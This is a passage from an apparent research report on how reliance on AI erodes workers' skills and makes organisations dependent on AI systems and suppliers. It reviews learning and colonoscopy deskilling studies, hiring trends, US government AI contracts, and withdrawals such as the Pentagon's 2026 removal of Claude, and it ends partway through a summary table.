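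Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a small experiment with professional programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that people who supervise AI-written code particularly need. Programmers who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on how they did so, while those who used it to understand the code averaged between 65% and 86%. The programmers chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable.

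Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall effect. They had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it in up to 35 minutes. A random half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a second test a week later, the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Some students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, though nobody did during the second. Leaving out known offenders lowers the first gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them.

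Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other experiments on AI and learning and also found a gain, averaging 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But many of those experiments used AI adapted for teaching, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. Some experiments have found no effect. In one with 117 participants by Fan and colleagues (2025), ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026).

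Time may explain part of the disagreement. Students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment spent about as long on the task with AI as without it, and used the time they saved on writing to read and search. Pupils doing homework can stop earlier instead. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), they estimate that adopting AI raised homework marks but lowered marks in closed-book exams and, later, in entrance examinations. The exam losses were concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as pupils without AI scored as well as those pupils did. The study was not randomised, so fast finishers may differ in other ways. The result is still worrying for workplaces, because employers usually adopt AI to save time and seldom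 give the saved hours back to staff for study.

How people use AI also matters. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. That AI group probably had fewer than ten students. Better evidence comes from six other experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI tool as a tutor. This raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments and made no clear difference to learning in the other two.

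It is easier to keep AI from wearing away a skill than to use AI to improve one. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that made people more aware of how much thinking they were leaving to an AI assistant. People who got the feedback asked the assistant for fewer answers, but they did not end up better at unaided work than people who had never had AI. By contrast, in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching kidney tissue while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take, and they did better than a control group even in tests without the guidance. Those trainees still did all the stitching themselves, whereas the system in the benefits office decides the claim.

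### A fall in skill or a fall in effort?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent randomised studies, with 1,222 participants across three experiments. In the first, adults solved twelve fraction problems, and some of them had access to GPT-5 while the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

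Part of that gap came from the design. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, avoided this problem by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the group without AI solving 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI.

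Adults do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the gap between the groups probably has other causes. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen problems themselves, which would have refreshed their memory. Those who had used AI may have been unwilling to start making an effort when it was removed, especially since their pay did not depend on their answers. A caseworker whose decision affects whether someone can pay the rent has more reason to try. Liu and colleagues also tested people only once, immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the gap would have closed by the tenth unaided problem or the next morning.

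### Experienced workers

Evidence on people who already had a skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such a system. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

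*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling. However, the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections from published replies: the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

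*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
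| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. However, the less experienced doctors had been gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

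In *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a gastroenterology journal, Pedersen and colleagues welcome a third colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal. By their account, detection without AI did not decline over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding growths learned faster. But they point out that three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI.

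Results from other occupations are mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied call-centre workers whose AI assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it, Yao reports. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, though the outages only show how they worked without it for a short time. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers AI for three months and then set them a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than colleagues who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers interpret this as AI teaching some juniors and doing the work for others.

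Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. It infers AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among programmers with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, markedly stronger signs were associated with rating gains about 18 points smaller, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among programmers who had qualified for those contests, the association was weaker and not significant. This difference between the groups was close to zero for people who had joined before AI tools appeared and largest for those who joined afterwards. The results fit never-skilling better than deskilling, but Yao could not observe AI use directly, and the pattern did not begin exactly when the tools came out.

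### Does lost skill come back?

No study here measured a loss of skill caused by AI and then followed the same people until they recovered. Pedersen and colleagues come closest, suggesting that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. They note that the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The suggestion is reasonable, but nobody measured the Norwegian doctors' unaided work while they were using AI, so they may have had no loss to recover from. For the experienced doctors among them, the average examination in the last phase came about four months after the average one with AI, so if they did lose some skill, they had largely regained it within months.

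An eye-tracking study cited by Pedersen and colleagues gives another reason to expect quick recovery in this case. Doctors in the study moved their eyes less when AI was also monitoring the screen. If the Polish doctors carried that habit over to examinations without AI, they would have missed growths they still knew how to recognise. People can probably correct a habit of looking less carefully sooner than relearn what an adenoma looks like.

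*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is in principle the easiest kind of skill damage to repair, because people can resume the practice they gave up. Recovery time probably varies a great deal between skills. *The enrichment paradox* estimates decay rates from findings in several fields, and these differ about 25-fold, with flying skills decaying slowest and exam knowledge fastest. The estimates are rough, and the one for exams uses Bastani and colleagues' pupils, who may never have learned the material. Pilots kept their manual flying skills well but got worse at the mental work that automation had fully taken over. This suggests that office staff may lose the judgement to make a decision long before they forget how to enter it.

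*AI as Teammate* also describes deskilling as the most visible kind of damage, but seeing it requires testing people without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who had chosen to use AI solved 3.42 items a minute once it was gone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The AI users' earlier results had overstated how well they could work alone, while the others' had slightly understated it. A manager who sees only assisted work would also overestimate what people can do without AI. Huang and Vishnoi recommend setting unaided tasks at random, since people who choose which tasks to do alone may pick the ones they are still good at.

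A quick recovery among experienced staff would help the benefits office only a little. Its eleven remaining caseworkers still handle appeals and may need just a few weeks to readjust to simple claims. The other thirty have never decided a claim, and studies of doctors regaining their skills don't show how long it would take them to learn. Colonoscopy is slow to learn from scratch, and Pedersen and colleagues cite research estimating that trainees need 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to reach adequate detection. The office would also have to take experienced caseworkers off appeals to supervise the trainees.

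## Where is dependence on AI building up now?

The benefits office got stuck because it stopped training people, rebuilt its work around an AI system and relied on one supplier's price. Real organisations may be doing the same in 2026. Hiring figures, usage data, government contracts and plans for data centres give some idea of where it could be getting harder to go back, though they don't measure how hard it would be.

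### Fewer beginners

Employers who take on fewer beginners today will have fewer experienced people to fall back on later. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026).

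Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which a weak economy could explain. Employers who stopped recruiting because of a weak economy will probably start again when business improves, but they have less reason to if AI now does the work beginners used to do.

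Even the largest of these effects would deplete an occupation's skills slowly. Suppose people work for forty years, their ages are evenly spread, and employers start hiring 19% fewer beginners each year than before. After ten years the occupation is just under 5% smaller than it would have been, and after twenty years it is 9.5% smaller. An employer that stops recruiting altogether loses a quarter of its staff in the first ten years, or more if many of them are close to retirement. National averages could therefore show only a small decline while a few employers run out of staff.

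Employment figures also can't show whether the beginners firms do hire still learn the work. An office could hire its usual number of beginners every year and have them do nothing but approve an AI system's proposals.

### Work organised around AI

AI companies are handing over much of their own work to AI. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and somebody has to be able to maintain that code. The company also estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

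At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This is a good sign for the company's ability to work without AI, because people who steer a change have to know something about the program. But they may not be able to write the change themselves.

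A laboratory that gave up AI would lose at least the speed AI had added. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, which suggests the loss would be small. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Either the situation changed within weeks, or the two statements use different definitions of a speed-up.

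Outsiders can't easily settle such questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Some of the best evidence about dependence on AI may therefore already exist but remain confidential.

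For now, AI's weaknesses keep experts in practice. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. But they fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. People also still set research priorities and judge the results, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so AI's weaknesses may not keep experts in practice for long.

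Other users are changing how they work too. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. All of them worked for OpenAI, as staff or contractors. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest among people other than software developers, Codex's original audience. More than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of users who give Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours has grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

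Johnston and colleagues also found that 26.6% of users have "skills", which are shared instructions for complex workflows. Skills could make it harder or easier to go back. A team that builds hundreds of them around one agent may have to rewrite and retest them for another. But a skill also records how to do a job, and a good one could help a new employee learn it. If the benefits office had written down how it decided simple claims, its thirty recruits would have had some guidance.

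Within OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. People there left a tool they used every day once they had a better one, but both tools came from the same company, and switching meant delegating more to AI.

### The one-dollar contracts

Many US government agencies have just faced a milder version of the benefits office's price rise. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, obtained AI for almost nothing under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI charged $1 per agency, Anthropic $1 per user, and Google $0.47 per agency for a year. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares such offers to the "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warns that they are not really free.

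The introductory deals began to run out in September 2026, and the suppliers took different approaches:

- OpenAI moved to charging for tokens, the small pieces of text in which suppliers measure use. Agencies pay half the normal price until the end of 2028, with no access fee and no minimum spend, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.
- Anthropic extended its old price by a month and then offered 40% off tokens, also with no minimum, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.
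- Google has kept its price of $0.47 and extended the deal twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, as Will reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

So far, no supplier has used the end of its introductory deal to charge agencies the full price. Agencies can also leave more easily because there is no minimum spend, so they can cut their use gradually and pay less each month. But Wilkinson describes agencies as struggling with a "dependency on promotional pricing", and reports that the analyst firm Gartner has warned that charging by use makes costs hard to predict.

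The General Services Administration credits OneGov's AI tools with savings of $1.4 billion for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. If it measured those savings against normal prices, the tools would have cost roughly $400 per employee without the deals. Most agencies could manage half that, or $200 per employee, but the bill could grow quickly if employees start using agents. *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that agents use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as simple chatbot queries. As a rough illustration, that would raise the $200 to between $1,000 and $6,000.

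The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has already argued that it cannot change AI suppliers. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports that ten months later the department announced it would buy more of the service without open competition. The department argued that only Claude would do because it required "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". By that reasoning, an agency's current supplier would always be the only one that qualifies.

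Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She also pointed out that the department had described fairly general chatbot services, and suspected that it wanted to avoid the trouble of switching. If so, switching would be inconvenient, but the department isn't necessarily locked in.

Other evidence from the same department supports the milder reading. The award is meant to be temporary, and the department plans a competition in which several suppliers can win contracts. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, began moving its chatbot Elsa from Claude to Google's Gemini earlier in 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to a governmentwide ban on the company. The move shows that the agency could start to switch but not how easily it could finish,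 because nobody has published what the move cost or how well Elsa worked afterwards.

Function lock-in seems less likely here. The department's employees drafted and summarised documents without Claude until December 2025, and most of them presumably still can. That share will shrink as people leave and their replacements learn the job with AI.

### Data centres

Companies and governments also commit themselves to AI by building data centres for it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts of power in 2030, compared with about 60 in 2023. AI could account for around 70% of their capacity. The European Union plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness,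 agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

Much of this spending is a sunk cost, and in Dixit's model sunk costs keep firms in a market through long periods of losses. The owner of a finished data centre will keep selling computing as long as the price covers the running costs, even if the owner never recovers the cost of construction. This ties the owner to AI much more than it ties customers. Spare capacity tends to push prices down, and building a data centre does not itself cause customers such as benefits offices to lose caseworkers.

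Public spending on computing centres could still affect customers through politics. A government that has spent billions on the centres has a reason to want its own offices to use them, and it may be slow to fund staff who could do the same work without them. The gigafactories might therefore strengthen function lock-in. They might also weaken vendor lock-in. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, presents them as part of a push for technological sovereignty, which would make European offices less dependent on foreign suppliers.

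Schön and colleagues recommend that regulators require an assessment of environmental and social effects before any major expansion of AI infrastructure. That would also be a good time to assess reversibility, because a government can change a plan far more cheaply than a finished building.

### Changing suppliers is getting easier

The best evidence against vendor lock-in comes from models that anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared benchmark scores and calculated that on 3 December the best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A customer whose supplier triples its price can therefore move to a model about as good as the one it was using a few months ago.

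This limits how much any supplier can charge, but only loosely, because a customer has to find the computers and staff to run the model, or pay another company to do it, and then check that the model works on the customer's own files. The benefits office can't learn from a benchmark score whether a new model will read its forty-year-old claim forms correctly.

Cheaper models also give customers more choice. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, scored Meta's Muse Ember at 36 on its ability index and the larger Muse Wonder at 44 (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, 2026). Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task and may be good enough for routine letters. Cheaper models won't necessarily lower bills, though, because people may respond by delegating more. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents.

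The federal government already buys AI from several suppliers. More than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, the Department of Health and Human Services relies on Claude, and other agencies can use Gemini at Google's introductory price. Buying from several suppliers gives the government bargaining power and some experience with each, but it does much less to protect a department that has built its procedures around one of them.

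All of this makes it easier to switch from one AI to another, which may make it harder to do without AI altogether. When managers can choose between cheap, capable and interchangeable models, they have less reason to worry about handing the next task to AI, and less reason to pay for trainees. An organisation that avoids vendor lock-in completely could therefore reach function lock-in sooner.

The table rates each channel as of late 2026. "Low" means an organisation could probably go back within months at modest cost. "Moderate" means the cost of going back seems to be rising, though nobody has shown that organisations are unable to do it. "High" would require a documented failed attempt to go back.

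| Channel | Vendor lock-in | Function lock-in | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of beginners | Low, because the lost skills have little to do with any one supplier | Moderate, and slow to appear | How many beginners in each occupation still learn to do the work unaided |
| Workflows and software | Low to moderate, depending on how much a team must rewrite for another agent | Moderate, because people still steer most changes at DeepMind but AI writes most of the code | How much of its normal work a team can finish in a planned week without AI |
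| US government contracts | Moderate at Health and Human Services, apparently lower for the government as a whole | Low, because most staff did the same work without AI until recently | The full cost and duration of a completed move from one supplier to another |
| Data centres | Low for customers, since more capacity gives them more choice | Low now, but public investment could create pressure to keep using AI | Whether offices with a stake in AI infrastructure spend less on fallback capacity |

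## What happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn?

An organisation finds out how much it depends on an AI system when it tries to stop using it. Since 2023, governments, school districts and AI companies have withdrawn several systems in use, some for days and others permanently. The largest of these withdrawals was in 2026, when the US Defense Department removed Anthropic's model Claude from its networks.

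### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The Pentagon mainly used it there to sift and summarise intelligence reports, a source told CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). The software company Palantir also built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military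 uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets.

The vetting tested whether the Pentagon could use Claude safely, but not whether it could stop using it. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was and that they risked losing access (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, 2026). Michael has since said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whoever supplied it.

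### Seven months to leave

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat makes little sense unless the Pentagon badly wanted to keep the system.

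Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

That made the deadline 27 August, but it soon moved. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the change through a series of memos. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the department 180 days, until 2 September. On 2 April she signed a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force took seven weeks to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory took another seven weeks to formally notify contractors,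 who then had less than eight weeks to meet the laboratory's own deadline of 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but much of the seven months was evidently spent passing the order down the hierarchy.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products (cited in 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The removal therefore took a little over seven months and ended about five weeks after the first deadline. 정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

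The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work, and the last tenth of a migration may well be the hardest. He also said that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". If so, the Pentagon dealt early with one of its harder cases, since Claude was built deeply into that system. But he had an interest in presenting the move as a success, and gave no exact date.

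### What the removal cost

Only part of what the withdrawal involved is known. Installing a different model was quick, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. Replacing what people had built around the old one took longer. Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software because Maven used many prompts and workflows that its builders had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Air Force Times (2026). Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data. Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude, which is difficult when one company's software runs on another's.

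Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, estimated in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished the whole removal in seven months. Either the estimate was too pessimistic for most systems, or officials approved the replacements faster than usual. If they did approve them faster, they may have checked them less thoroughly, a drawback that would not appear in any budget.

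People had to relearn their work too. Users who had spent months with Claude knew which of its answers needed checking. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. This is a smaller version of the skill problem in the benefits office, because these users lost only their skill at supervising one model and could probably learn to supervise another within months.

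It is harder to say whether the Pentagon ended up with worse tools. In March one contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. The models had changed in the meantime, and neither man cited test results. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which could not build agents or work inside an inbox, and a better model would not have removed those limits.

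### Why it was possible

The Pentagon had several advantages that other organisations may lack. One was that the president and the defence secretary had both given the order, so no unit could refuse it openly. Even so, one agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement, and some Pentagon staff were slow to replace Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The Marine Corps was quicker. One of its colonels told Janes that by 20 March it had decided not to use Claude in Maven.

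Anthropic did not obstruct the Pentagon's move away from Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if the department wanted another supplier. The government also required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If Anthropic had switched Claude off on 27 February, the Pentagon would have lost it a day before the war with Iran began. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, still expected to need more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

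Rival suppliers were ready to step in. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the ban. Claude's role was also fairly shallow. Kahn described it as a chatbot that sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. An agent that carried out whole procedures by itself would probably have been harder to remove.

With all this help, the Pentagon showed that even a very large organisation can escape vendor lock-in, and faster than some of its own contractors expected. It also became less dependent on any one supplier, because it replaced Claude with models from several companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Google.

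### The work stayed with AI

The Pentagon did not try to stop using AI, but a few tasks did go back to people. An official told Reuters in March that staff were now using tools such as Microsoft Excel for some of the large dataset searches that Claude used to run, and described the change as wasteful. This was the only part of the withdrawal that tested function lock-in, and it went reasonably well in that people could still do the work. But Claude had been on the classified networks for less than two years, so many of these people had presumably done such searches without it.

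For other work, people might have been unable to take over again even if the analysts had kept all their skills. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the Iran war, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. A staff that could handle the old volume could not handle this one. An organisation can therefore lose the ability to work without AI, even if it keeps its staff and their skills, by taking on more work than they could do themselves. The same could happen in the benefits office if the ministry saw how quickly the system decides claims and promised every claimant an answer within a day.

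Meanwhile the Pentagon was delegating more work to AI. It was becoming less dependent on one company, since by September its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, offered both ChatGPT and Grok. But at least one office was becoming more dependent on AI itself. An official there had told staff not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn how to use it.

### Could the Pentagon go back to Claude?

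The ban may be reversible. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a different law, two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, as Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing.

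A court victory for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back, because the San Francisco judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. In March, some officials and contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them quickly return to it. To return now, they would have to give up whatever they have built around ChatGPT and Grok and go through security approval again. The move could outlast the dispute that caused it, which is the kind of hysteresis Dixit described in firms.

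### When an older model fills the gap

Suppliers can also withdraw a model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several earlier models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

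OpenAI brought GPT-4o back easily because it still had the model and the computers to run it. Users could only complain, so whether the withdrawal was reversible depends on who wanted to reverse it. The 0.1% figure also overstates how willingly people moved on, since OpenAI had made a newer model the default and charged for access to the old one. Even so, very few people seem to have needed a model that many had demanded back six months earlier.

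On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market, and the company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For 19 days, customers had to use Anthropic's less advanced models, go to a competitor or wait.

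A 19-day gap can show whether an organisation is able to cope with an outage, but it is weak evidence of whether the organisation could give up the model permanently. Customers who expect a model to return have little reason to rebuild their workflows or hire anyone, and they can put off difficult tasks until it does. Neither withdrawal required anybody to work without AI, so the two cases provide little evidence about function lock-in.

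### When people take the work back

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Under these bans, the work goes back to people, since pupils have to write their own essays again.

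A school can withdraw AI more easily than most employers can. Its teachers taught without AI for years, and most of them still work there. A school also loses no output when a pupil takes three hours over an essay that AI could write in a minute, because the essay is meant to help the pupil learn. The districts can't easily enforce a ban on AI in homework, though, so pupils may keep using it out of their teachers' sight. It is also too early to know how well pupils who learned to write with AI will write without it.

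Waymo's case is different because its machines replace drivers. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

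Passengers who needed the freeway could take a taxi, drive themselves or take a slower route in a Waymo. The pause was easy because people still do nearly all driving, and Waymo depends on its freeway service far more than the public does. If driverless cars had carried most commuters for twenty years, many people would have had no licence, no car or no recent driving practice when the same order came.

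The best measurements of what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool come from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered.

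Some of this quick recovery may have come from programmers who had regained access to ChatGPT rather than returned to unaided work, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later analysis by the same economists, covered more than 36,000 programmers. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The Italian results are a baseline for how easily people can give up AI soon after they start using it, since ChatGPT was only four months old and nobody had had time to lose a skill or skip an intake of trainees.

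The table groups the cases by what took the place of the withdrawn system.

| What took over | Withdrawal | Who ordered it | How long it took or lasted | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's AI | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The president and the defence secretary | Seven months to remove, and still banned | Vendor lock-in |
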